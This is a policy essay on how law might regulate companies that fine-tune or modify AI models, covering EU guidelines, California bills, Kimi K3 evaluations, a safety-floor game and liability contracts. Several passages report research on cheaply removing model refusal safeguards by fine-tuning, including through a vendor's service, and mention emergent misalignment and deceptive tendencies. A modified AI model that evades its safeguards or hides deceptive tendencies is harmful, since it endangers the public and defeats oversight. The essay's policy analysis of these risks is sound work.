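The best-known measurements of added capability come from a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues. For each change to a finished model, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the "compute-equivalent gain". If a change raises the model's test score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. Williams and colleagues report that most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many above 20, even though fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training.

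This matters for any law with a compute threshold. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would do as well on the task as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second model is over California's threshold, but the first is well under it, and the modification would barely change its total compute. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model among four ways to reach frontier ability below a threshold. The 2023 gains came from older models and particular benchmarks, though, so they don't show how much a modifier could add to a 2026 model's skill at, say, biology.

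Many of these improvements are legitimate. A security firm might modify a model to make it better at finding flaws in its clients' software, and an attacker could use the same skill.

Safeguards are easier to damage. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but research that Williams and colleagues cite found that modifiers can cheaply undo this training while keeping most of the model's abilities. One team did so through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company's checks didn't catch it. Another team found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, both in open-weight models and in models that customers use through an API.

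In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management researcher Matthias Holweg draw on more recent work to report that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in how a model behaves. If the notes firm taught its model some cardiology abbreviations, it might unknowingly make the model more likely to answer questions about poisons. Tests on clinical summaries wouldn't reveal the change.

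In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique that would let the original developer predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model and leave a margin for it. They doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments. When Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable cases of a modifier causing concrete harm, they found surprisingly few. They think this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification, and not the original model, led to the harm. That is plausible, but the case for regulating modifiers still rests mostly on harm they could cause.

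### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point, so somebody has to choose one. The European Commission (2025) did so in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

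For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the line is therefore 10²⁶. Suppose the notes firm fine-tunes a model of that size with 70 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of discharge letters. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations,

or roughly 240,000 times less than the line. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, the firm would still be about 24,000 times below it. To reach the line with the 70-billion-parameter model, the firm would need some 240 trillion tokens, about 16 times as much text as the leading models of early 2025 learned from in pretraining.

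Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of a legal threshold. That is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If the developer in the example kept its compute secret and the firm couldn't estimate it, the firm's cutoff would be 30 times lower, but the firm would still use only about 1/8,000 of that amount.

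The fallback could matter more for smaller open-weight models. A company that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens would use about 4.2 × 10²² operations. If the model posed no systemic risk and the company couldn't estimate the original's training compute, the fallback would make the company a provider. If it knew that the original had taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, and the company would be far below it.

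### Why the line rises with the model

The Commission made the line relative because the same modification costs more on a larger model. When a modifier retrains the whole model, the parameters and the six in the compute formula appear in both the original figure and the new one, so they cancel out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new tokens ÷ original tokens

In effect, a modifier becomes responsible under the rule if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did, whatever the size of the model. A fixed threshold would have been stricter on someone who trained a large model on a given amount of additional text than on someone who trained a small model on the same text.

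That is fair between modifiers, but it lets those who change the most powerful models use the most computation before they become providers. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider, because the threshold for that model is 10²⁵. If it uses the same amount on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, it doesn't. Yet the larger model probably has more dangerous abilities that a careless change could release.

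The Commission first considered a much stricter threshold. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, its April 2025 draft fixed the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The notes firm would have reached that by training on about seven billion tokens. Hacker and Holweg add that the draft had a separate test for systemic risk that would have covered a modifier whose work took the combined total past 10²⁵ operations for the first time.

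The final guidelines' section on modifiers omits this combined test, which leaves a gap. If a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold, a modifier that adds 2 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But the modifier doesn't count as the provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. Several modifiers in succession could also add a lot of compute in total while each stayed below a third.

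### What a new provider has to do

For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold takes on fairly light duties. It must document only its own changes and the data it added, and its copyright policy need cover only that data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

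The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which they call "primarily forward-looking". If modifiers keep increasing their use of reinforcement learning, more of them may become providers, but the notes firm won't.

It isn't always clear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes one through an API, the original developer may still control the weights, which may matter under the guidelines. OpenAI might therefore remain responsible for a version that the notes firm ordered and paid for.

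A firm can also become a model's provider without changing it. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. A small firm that downloaded such a model without reading the licence could end up with duties for a model it knows little about.

### What a compute count leaves out

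Removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute, so the one-third rule is nearly useless for detecting it. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that turns a systemic-risk model into a "hate bot" by fine-tuning it on hate speech. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and the modifier used far less compute than the one-third threshold. A chatbot isn't a high-risk system either, so the AI Act might not require anybody to test the new version for systemic risk.

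The Commission has some room to respond. Its underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the compute figure in the guidelines is indicative. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in its own answers, the Commission describes the one-third figure as though it were the whole test, and a modifier that relied on those answers would have good reason to complain if officials later treated it as a provider.

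Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short, structured review of what the change might do. If the scan found a major risk, the modifier would count as a provider however little compute it had used. The scan would cover configuration as well as fine-tuning. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally raise no concern, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would.

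This is much closer to what should matter in a safety law. But the modifier carries out the scan, and if it finds a major risk, it takes on expensive duties. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect firms to arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers. Such firms would have a strong reason to scan quickly and find nothing, so a regulator would need to check at least some of the results.

Another possibility is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

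distance = |change in capability 1| + |change in capability 2| + …

Suppose a model scores 3, 4, 2 and 3 on four capabilities, and a modifier raises the last score to 5. The distance is 2, so if the legal limit is 1.5, the result counts as a new model. The authors prefer a simple sum partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so the measure would capture a series of small modifications. They leave the limit to policymakers.

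But a modifier could remove every safeguard and leave all four scores at 3, 4, 2 and 3, so the distance would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a change in a model's tendencies can change its risk even when its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. For now, their main measure covers added capability but not the risk from changed tendencies.

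*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises the more basic objection that proposals of this kind measure changes to a model without first defining what the model is. For example, if a filter that blocks dangerous answers is separate software, it is unclear whether switching it off modifies the model, although the answer should hardly matter for safety.

### California's two approaches

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning didn't meet both conditions, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer's duty to guard against severe harm would have extended to it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold.

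The bill therefore always made someone responsible for a model, but it also made the original developer answer for changes it might never hear about. Open-weight developers were the most worried, even though the final text required them to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so the $10 million floor would have exempted nobody at first. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite, the floor could have exempted some modifiers after a little over two years.

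SB 53 has no fine-tuning threshold. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run together with any used when the developer later applies fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications to an earlier model. A fine-tuned frontier model therefore still has a total above 10²⁶ operations. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so the law does not cover the notes firm.

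The two definitions together leave a gap much like the EU's. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so the model would probably have no frontier developer. A court might try hard to avoid that conclusion, but the wording makes it difficult.

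The table applies each rule to the notes firm, which uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

| Rule | Compute at which the firm becomes responsible for the model | How far below it the firm is |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | More than 10²⁶ | About 240,000 times |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8,000 times |
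| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵, and more than $10 million | About 71,000 times |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, all used by the firm itself | About 240,000 times |

A small firm that modifies a frontier model therefore falls outside all of these rules, and moderate changes to the thresholds wouldn't bring it in. Even if the EU lowered its fraction from a third to a thousandth, the firm would still be about 700 times below the threshold. Legislators who want to cover small but dangerous changes need a trigger other than compute.

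### Kimi K3 as a test

Williams and colleagues set out three options, which legislators can combine: regulating modifiers directly, requiring the original developers to limit risky modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law under which people sue for harm. All three are harder to apply to open-weight models than to closed ones.

A recent example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters on July 27, 2026, for anyone to download and fine-tune. It had opened the model to customers about ten days earlier. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights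 let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't.

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. On a 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

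Still, Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting offensive work during the tests. CAISI (2026) had found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June.

### Regulating the modifiers

The main advantage of putting duties on modifiers is that a regulator could act against the company that made a dangerous change, instead of asking the original developer to address it. The original developer of an open-weight model may be unable to do anything, and in Moonshot's case it is also based in Beijing. Modifiers that hold the weights can at least test and repair their own versions. Even with a simple duty to register, officials would learn who is changing which models, which they currently know very little about.

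Williams and colleagues worry most about the number and variety of modifiers. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, some of which might give up or ignore the law. A regulator would struggle to find every modifier, and those most determined to do harm wouldn't register.

The size of the largest open-weight models makes this a little easier. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most will rent it or use a company that runs the model for them. Willison (2026) noted soon after the release that one online marketplace already offered Kimi K3 from seven providers, few enough for a regulator to contact each one. Williams and colleagues suggest further research on whether such hosts should have duties of their own. For open-weight models, hosts may be the most practical place to start,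 but regulating them works less well for small models, which people can run and alter at home.

Rules on modifiers also achieve little if the original model has few safeguards. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 to attack company networks may not need to modify it first, in which case a law on modification would not apply to them.

### Making developers limit risky changes

Developers of closed models have considerable control over how others modify them. They can check who their customers are, limit how much fine-tuning customers do, watch for signs of misuse and end access. They can also test modifications themselves before release and leave a margin when they judge whether a model is safe. Several already do some of this. A law could require all of them to take these measures without regulating thousands of modifiers.

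Williams and colleagues warn that a developer facing penalties for its customers' changes might forbid most changes, or store and inspect everything customers do. Such monitoring would be a serious matter for a hospital with confidential records. If the duty fell only on the main developer, that developer might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

For open-weight models, most of these measures are impractical after release. Before release, the developer can test how dangerous the model becomes when someone modifies it, remove hazardous material from the training data, or decide not to publish. Moonshot's timetable shows there can be time for outside tests. The two governments published their results on July 23, four days before the weights appeared. A law could require developers to wait for such results and respond to them.

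The central disagreement about open-weight models is probably how much a legislature should demand at that stage. If modifiers can cheaply remove safeguards, and nobody can predict how far later fine-tuning will change a model, a developer can't honestly promise that its published model will stay safe. A strict duty would then amount to a ban on publishing capable models. Such a ban may be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but for other models it would sacrifice real benefits. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, which is highly critical of Chinese models' safeguards, acknowledges that American users can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware. A hospital running such a model could likewise keep its patients' records on its own computers.

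Licences give developers some influence after release, at least over reputable companies. Moonshot's licence requires certain businesses that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement once they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. A developer could use a similar clause to require large hosts to keep safeguards in place.

The EU guidelines exempt some open-source developers from documentation duties, but not those whose licence requires separate commercial agreements, as Moonshot's clause does, or whose model has systemic risk. The guidelines do allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, so a developer whose model has no systemic risk could forbid such uses and keep its exemption.

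### Relying on guidance and the courts

Guidance is quick to write and easy to change. Williams and colleagues suggest that it should tell modifiers to choose models with proper documentation, avoid changes likely to raise risk, and assess any change they suspect has raised it. Developers would warn modifiers about risky changes and recommend tests for the modified model. This would help the notes firm, which wants a safe product and mainly lacks information. Courts might also treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

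Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and it costs careful firms little until something goes wrong. In the EU, Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as a manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, which would make it potentially liable for defects. They want the directive and the AI Act to use the same test of substantial modification. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third compute threshold, hardly any modifier would count as a manufacturer, which is another reason Hacker and Holweg add the consequence scan.

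Courts are least useful when no one knows who modified the model. A patient can sue the company whose name is on the notes software, but a business whose network was attacked using a modified copy of Kimi K3 might never learn who ran the copy, let alone who altered it. Even if the victim could identify a defendant, it would have to show that the modification caused the harm, and the defendant would have most of the evidence.

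### A narrower rule for modifiers

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately, and they want any law on frontier developers to require them to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate modifiers only if modified models continued to cause harm despite these measures. They sketch a test for deciding which modifiers to regulate that doesn't depend on compute alone. The law must already regulate the original model, and the modifier must either have knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer. A modifier that met the test would have to register and show either that its change hadn't raised the risk too much or that it had dealt with the problem.

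| Change to a regulated model | EU one-third rule | Hacker and Holweg's test | Williams and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes firm weakens safeguards without knowing it | Not covered | Covered only if the scan reveals a major risk | Not covered, unless it had reason to suspect a problem |
| An individual deliberately removes the safeguards and publishes the result | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
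| A security firm makes the model much better at finding software flaws | Not covered, unless it used a great deal of compute | Covered if the scan reveals a major risk | Probably covered |
| A company adds 40% more training on harmless text | Covered | Covered, unless strong evidence shows the risk is unchanged | Possibly covered, since heavy use of compute is a warning sign |

Williams and colleagues' test seems the best of these for deliberate changes. Firms are also much less likely to trigger it by accident than a rule covering all fine-tuning, so most small firms could ignore it. Its weak point is the word "knowingly", which, like a trigger based on known capabilities, gives firms a reason not to test. The developer could supply a short set of dangerous requests for modifiers to try before and after fine-tuning, which might take the notes firm an afternoon. The law could make this check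 compulsory for anyone who sells a modified version of a regulated model.

The test also depends on the law already covering the right models. Williams and colleagues limit it to models already covered because they want to reinforce the rules on developers, not extend them to new models. But they accept that a less advanced model could become unacceptably dangerous after enough improvement. If the original fell below the compute threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 would have in California, someone could remove its safeguards, improve its hacking ability and publish it without meeting the first condition.

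## How a duty on one company changes what the others do

In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. The order was given to one developer, but American companies that used the models also lost access.

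A duty on one company can also change how much safety work the others do. The researcher Benjamin Laufer imagines a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might check less, knowing that the restaurants would inspect the food anyway. Diners would be safer only if the restaurants' extra inspections more than made up for the checks the suppliers dropped.

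### A game between two firms

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) studies this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In its model, a developer first raises the safety of an AI product from zero to a level b₀. An application firm, such as the maker of the clinical-notes software, then raises it further to b₁ or leaves it unchanged. A safer finished product earns more, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and adding twice as much costs four times as much.

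Before either firm invests, a regulator may set a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for the developer's model, the finished product or both. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The full game also lets the firms invest in performance, but the main effect appears with safety alone. If the cost and revenue rates are 1 and the firms share revenue equally, then:

developer's earnings = b₁/2 − b₀²

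application firm's earnings = b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

The units are arbitrary, so a safety level of 0.5 doesn't mean "half safe".

With no rule, the application firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.25 regardless of how much the developer contributed. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. The product's total safety is therefore 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875, which is 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs.

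Now suppose the regulator requires the application firm to sell nothing below 0.49. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.49 because the developer now earns more by doing no safety work. If the developer does none, the application firm must reach 0.49 by itself or have nothing to sell. It spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, and the 0.0049 left over is still better than walking away. The developer then earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875.

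Somewhat lower floors reduce safety more. A developer that does nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 therefore makes the product nearly a quarter less safe than it would be with no law. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer than before.

If the regulator instead sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer alone, the application firm still adds its 0.25 and safety reaches 0.75. The developer pays for the whole improvement, and its earnings fall to 0.125. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety reaches 1 and both firms earn more than with no rule.

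| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Application firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the application firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the application firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Floor of 1 on the application firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

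Laufer and colleagues report a safety level of 0.5 when there is no rule, and find that floors of 0.5 and 1 give the two firms their highest combined earnings. The other figures, including the range from 0.375 to 0.5, are calculated from the two formulas.

### Why one rule backfires and two can help

With no rule, a developer that cuts its safety work by 0.1 makes the product 0.1 less safe, because the application firm adds 0.25 in any case. The developer then loses revenue, which gives it a reason not to cut. Once the law requires the application firm to bring the product up to a fixed safety level, that firm must make up the difference, so the developer can save money without the product falling below that level.

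A strong floor on the application firm requires the finished product to be safer than it would have been with no rule, so it does not backfire. With a floor of 1, the developer even does slightly more safety work than before, but only just enough to keep the application firm in the deal. The developer takes all the profit. If the floor is above 2, nobody makes the product.

Adding a weak floor for the developer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the regulator requires 0.1 from the developer and 0.45 from the finished product. The developer does exactly 0.1, the application firm brings the product up to 0.45, and the product is still less safe than it would have been with no law. To keep the law from backfiring when the product's floor is 0.49, the developer's floor has to be about 0.24, which is almost as much as the developer would have done voluntarily.

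Restricting both firms can leave both richer because the law holds them to a deal that would otherwise fail. Suppose that, with no law, the developer promises to reach 0.5 and the application firm promises to then reach 1. Once the developer has done its part, the application firm can keep its promise and earn 0.25, or stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125, so it will stop. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it could have earned without the deal, so a developer that sees this coming won't begin. A law with floors of 0.5 and 1 makes both promises credible, and a single company that owned both firms would choose the same levels.

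A contract could in principle achieve the same result if it fixed both firms' safety levels and a court could check them. Laufer and colleagues consider only contracts that divide the revenue. They simulated 49,686 games in which the firms bargained over their shares, and some safety floors still backfired under each of the three bargaining rules. They acknowledge that other kinds of contract might work better.

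### From the game to real companies

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the application firm backfires whenever costs rise in this way and the firms would otherwise put some work into both safety and performance. But they have no data from real companies, and they present the result as a possibility, not a forecast. In their bargaining simulations, only a narrow range of floors backfired, and the harm was modest, while a wider range of rules benefited both firms.

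In one comparison from another industry, Amazon denied liability for fatal crashes involving delivery firms that worked for it. It said the contractors were responsible, although investigators had documented strict policies that put those contractors under pressure. This is decent evidence that a large company will use a smaller partner's duties to limit its own, but it isn't evidence that a weak safety rule left the public worse off than no rule would have.

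The most important assumption for legislators is probably that the floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work and the application firm's work both count towards it. Many real duties instead apply to a company's own work. Suppose the law required the application firm to add at least 0.3 itself, for instance by validating the notes software on clinical cases, however safe the underlying model was. The developer could no longer cut its own safety work and rely on the application firm to make up the difference. It would still do best to contribute 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.55. This assumes that buyers value each extra unit of safety equally. If they valued extra safety less as the product improved, the developer might cut back somewhat. Still, most of the EU's duties for deployers, such as overseeing a tool and keeping its logs, apply to the deployer's own work, so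 the argument about backfiring applies to them much less directly.

The game also measures safety as a single number, which assumes the application firm can make up for anything the developer left out. A medical software firm can test summaries for missing allergies, but it can't find a deceptive tendency that the developer failed to look for. If a weak rule led the developer to skip that search, the loss of safety could be much worse than a fall from 0.5 to 0.49. But if a product could meet the legal standard only with the developer's help, the developer would have to help or lose the sale.

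A regulator must be able to measure safety before it can enforce a floor. The closest thing to a floor in current law is the EU's requirements that high-risk systems be accurate and secure, and the technical standards for them are late. Officials also usually won't know how safe the product would have been without a rule, so they can't tell whether a given floor is weak. An official who believes the industry is at 0.4 might propose a floor of 0.45, expecting a modest improvement. If the true figure is 0.5, the rule could make things worse.

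Some safety work is also worth nothing to buyers. A hospital will pay for accurate summaries, but perhaps not for safeguards that protect strangers from hackers. If the firms would have done none of this work voluntarily, a weak rule can't reduce it. The risk that a weak rule will backfire therefore applies mainly to the kinds of safety that customers already reward.

### Competition and customers in other industries

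The game has only one developer, but real application firms can choose among several. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition could reduce backfiring, and their formulas support this. Under the 0.49 floor, an application firm earns 0.0049 if it builds on a model whose developer neglected safety. If it switches to a rival developer's model that already has 0.25 of safety, the firm and the rival each earn 0.1875, so the first developer would lose its customer.

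But the application firm can reward safer developers only if it can tell which ones they are. A buyer can compare how often two models omit allergies from a test set of notes, but it can't easily compare how well two developers searched for hidden behaviour. Rules that make developers disclose their tests and known weaknesses would inform the public and let regulated customers put pressure on their suppliers. The medical software firm also needs a realistic option to switch suppliers. If it has spent a year fitting its product to one model, it may tolerate a lot of neglect from the developer before it starts again with another.

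A developer also sells the same model to many industries. Suppose ten industries of equal size use it, and the law sets a safety floor of 0.49 for one of them, healthcare. The developer would lose too much revenue in the other nine if it stopped its safety work, so it cuts its contribution to safety only from 0.25 to 0.225. Safety ends up at 0.49 in healthcare and 0.475 in the other industries. Only floors between 0.4875 and 0.5 would now reduce safety in healthcare, a much narrower range than before.

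The effect on the other nine industries is more persistent. If the regulator set a strong floor of 0.8 for healthcare, medical products would become far safer, but the developer would still cut its contribution to 0.225. Banks and schools would then get slightly less safe products because of a rule meant for hospitals. The loss is small in this example, and average safety across the ten industries still rises a little. But the loss is a reason to combine strict rules for particular industries with some duties on the developer, whose work all ten share.

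### Duties that reach customers by contract

Companies also respond to legal duties by rewriting their contracts. The Great American AI Act is a draft federal bill on frontier developers. The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister expects the bill's direct costs to fall largely on major developers, PYMNTS reports, and their obligations to spread through supplier contracts and purchasing requirements. A company outside the bill's scope could therefore face new demands from businesses it deals with.

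A developer that must report safety incidents to the government needs to hear about them first, so it may require the firm that makes the clinical-notes software to tell it about strange behaviour within a day or two. The software firm then needs the hospital to report to it even faster, and writes that into the hospital's contract. The hospital now has a duty to report under its contract, though no legislature has given it one. A developer may likewise ban uses classed as dangerous under its safety framework, and cut off customers who ignore the ban.

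A developer's usage policy has advantages over a statute. The developer can revise it in a week, apply it in every country where it sells, and enforce it by ending access, without waiting for a court. It can also set different terms for a hospital and an advertising agency. A legislature that regulates only five or ten developers may therefore affect thousands of other companies through these policies, at little cost to the government.

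However, the developer writes these terms mainly to protect itself. If it would be punished for a customer's misuse but gains little from a small clinic's business, it may ban medical uses instead of working out how to make them safe. With a bad law, the clinic could appeal to a regulator or vote against the lawmakers, but it can do neither about the developer's terms. Opponents of rules for users worry that such rules would slow adoption, and private terms can also slow it, with less public debate.

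Contracts also work only on customers whom the developer can identify and is willing to confront. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 gives it some control over large companies that sell the model as a service, but none over a criminal who downloads the weights.

A duty on deployers can also affect the companies that supply them. A hospital that must oversee its software properly has a reason to demand test results from the software firm, which must then ask the developer for information about the base model. A large hospital chain may get what it asks for, but a single clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms. Legislators who want small deployers to have this information will do better to require the developer to supply it, as Colorado does for tools used in important decisions, than to leave each deployer to negotiate for it.

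### Who pays when something goes wrong

A contract can also change who pays for a mistake. A developer's terms may require its customers to indemnify it against claims, which means promising to pay certain losses it suffers. The customers will then pay those losses even if a court finds the developer at fault.

Indemnities can undo a law that gives duties to both developers and deployers, because they let a developer pass its share of the liability to its customers. Suppose a developer's hiring model is biased, and the developer's share of the resulting claims will probably come to $3 million, spread evenly over 300 employers. Retraining the model would cost $1 million. A developer that has to pay its own share will retrain the model and save $2 million. If every employer has signed an indemnity, the developer saves nothing by retraining, and each employer faces an expected bill of $10,000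 for a fault it can't repair.

The 300 employers are unlikely to organise a joint offer to pay the developer to fix the model, even though they could offer up to $3 million. Each has only clicked "accept" on standard terms, and many won't know about the bias. A big customer may be able to get the clause removed or insist on a lower price. For everyone else, the indemnity has much the same effect as the weak floor in the game, since the developer can do less while someone else bears the consequences.

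Colorado's 2026 act limits this for discrimination claims. The act, as quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, makes an indemnity "contrary to public policy and void" if it covers a developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions that break the state's antidiscrimination laws when using the technology in important decisions. As Holland & Knight note, the state's 2024 act had no such provision. The developer could still raise its price to cover expected claims, perhaps by $10,000 per employer, but it would keep that money if it prevented the discrimination, so it would still have a good reason to retrain the model.

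Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that the ban on shifting liability may lead both developers and deployers to test their systems, even though the legislature dropped the rules that would have made deployers assess and manage the risk of discrimination. A company that tests can show a court that it took care. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on companies facing a realistic chance of being sued, and rejected applicants seldom discover that a model was biased against them. The law hasn't taken effect, so nobody yet knows whether it will change what companies do.

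Developers can also limit their liability under the act by defining the intended uses of their technology narrowly in their contracts, and they have a strong incentive to do so. According to Goodwin, a developer is liable if the deployer used the technology as intended and it materially influenced the decision behind the claim, while the deployer is liable for unintended uses. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* lists documentation, marketing and advertising among the evidence of what a developer intended.

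Clear limits help a careful customer, such as an employer that needs to know a tool was "not tested for ranking applicants over 50." But a developer could also approve so few uses that almost any practical use falls outside the list, and leave its customers with the blame. A court would have to decide whether the list was genuine. If the developer's sales team had promoted a tool for hiring, the developer would presumably find it much harder to rely on a clause that says the tool is not for hiring.

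The act gives a usage policy even more weight for consumer chatbots. Goodwin explains that such a chatbot is exempt if its acceptable use policy forbids using its output for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company can thus take its chatbot outside the law partly by adding a sentence to its terms. In the EU, a similar sentence can excuse a provider from helping customers who use its system for high-risk purposes. If an employer in either place ignores the sentence and ranks applicants with a chatbot, the company best able to explain the chatbot's flaws may have little legal reason to do so.

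Colorado also rules out joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the software firm 70% responsible and the employer 30%. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the applicant can collect only the employer's $30,000. This is fairer to the employer, which pays only for its own fault. But the victim bears the risk that a company at fault goes bankrupt, and employers have less reason to check whether a supplier could pay for its mistakes.

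The ban on indemnities covers only discrimination. If the notes software left out a penicillin allergy and the patient sued for negligence, the act would not stop the developer from using a contract clause to make the software firm or the hospital pay. Other law might, but a legislature that wants both the developer and its customers to take care over patient safety can't rely on giving each of them a duty. It also has to decide which of those duties a company may pay to avoid and which it may transfer to a customer by contract.

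## Five harms tested against each rule

Legislators can compare three rules by applying each one to the same harms and checking whether it covers someone who could have prevented them. A developer rule requires companies that train models above California's compute threshold to test them, maintain safeguards, protect the weights and control in-house use. A deployer rule requires organisations that use AI, or build products on other companies' models, to test for foreseeable harm in their own setting, limit what the software can do and keep people in charge of it. The third rule combines the two. All three are stricter than most current law, so that none fails merely because its duties are weak.

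Lawyers and economists often assign responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 AI summaries a year, and a doctor needs five minutes to check each one for missing allergies. Checking them all would take doctors more than 8,300 hours a year. If the medical software firm could instead spend $50,000 once on a feature that copies the allergy list from the patient's record, it would be the least-cost avoider, and the feature would protect every other customer too.

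A criminal can always prevent his own crime at no cost, but a safety duty won't persuade him to. It is therefore more useful to ask who, among those likely to obey, could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and whether they could have known about the danger in time.

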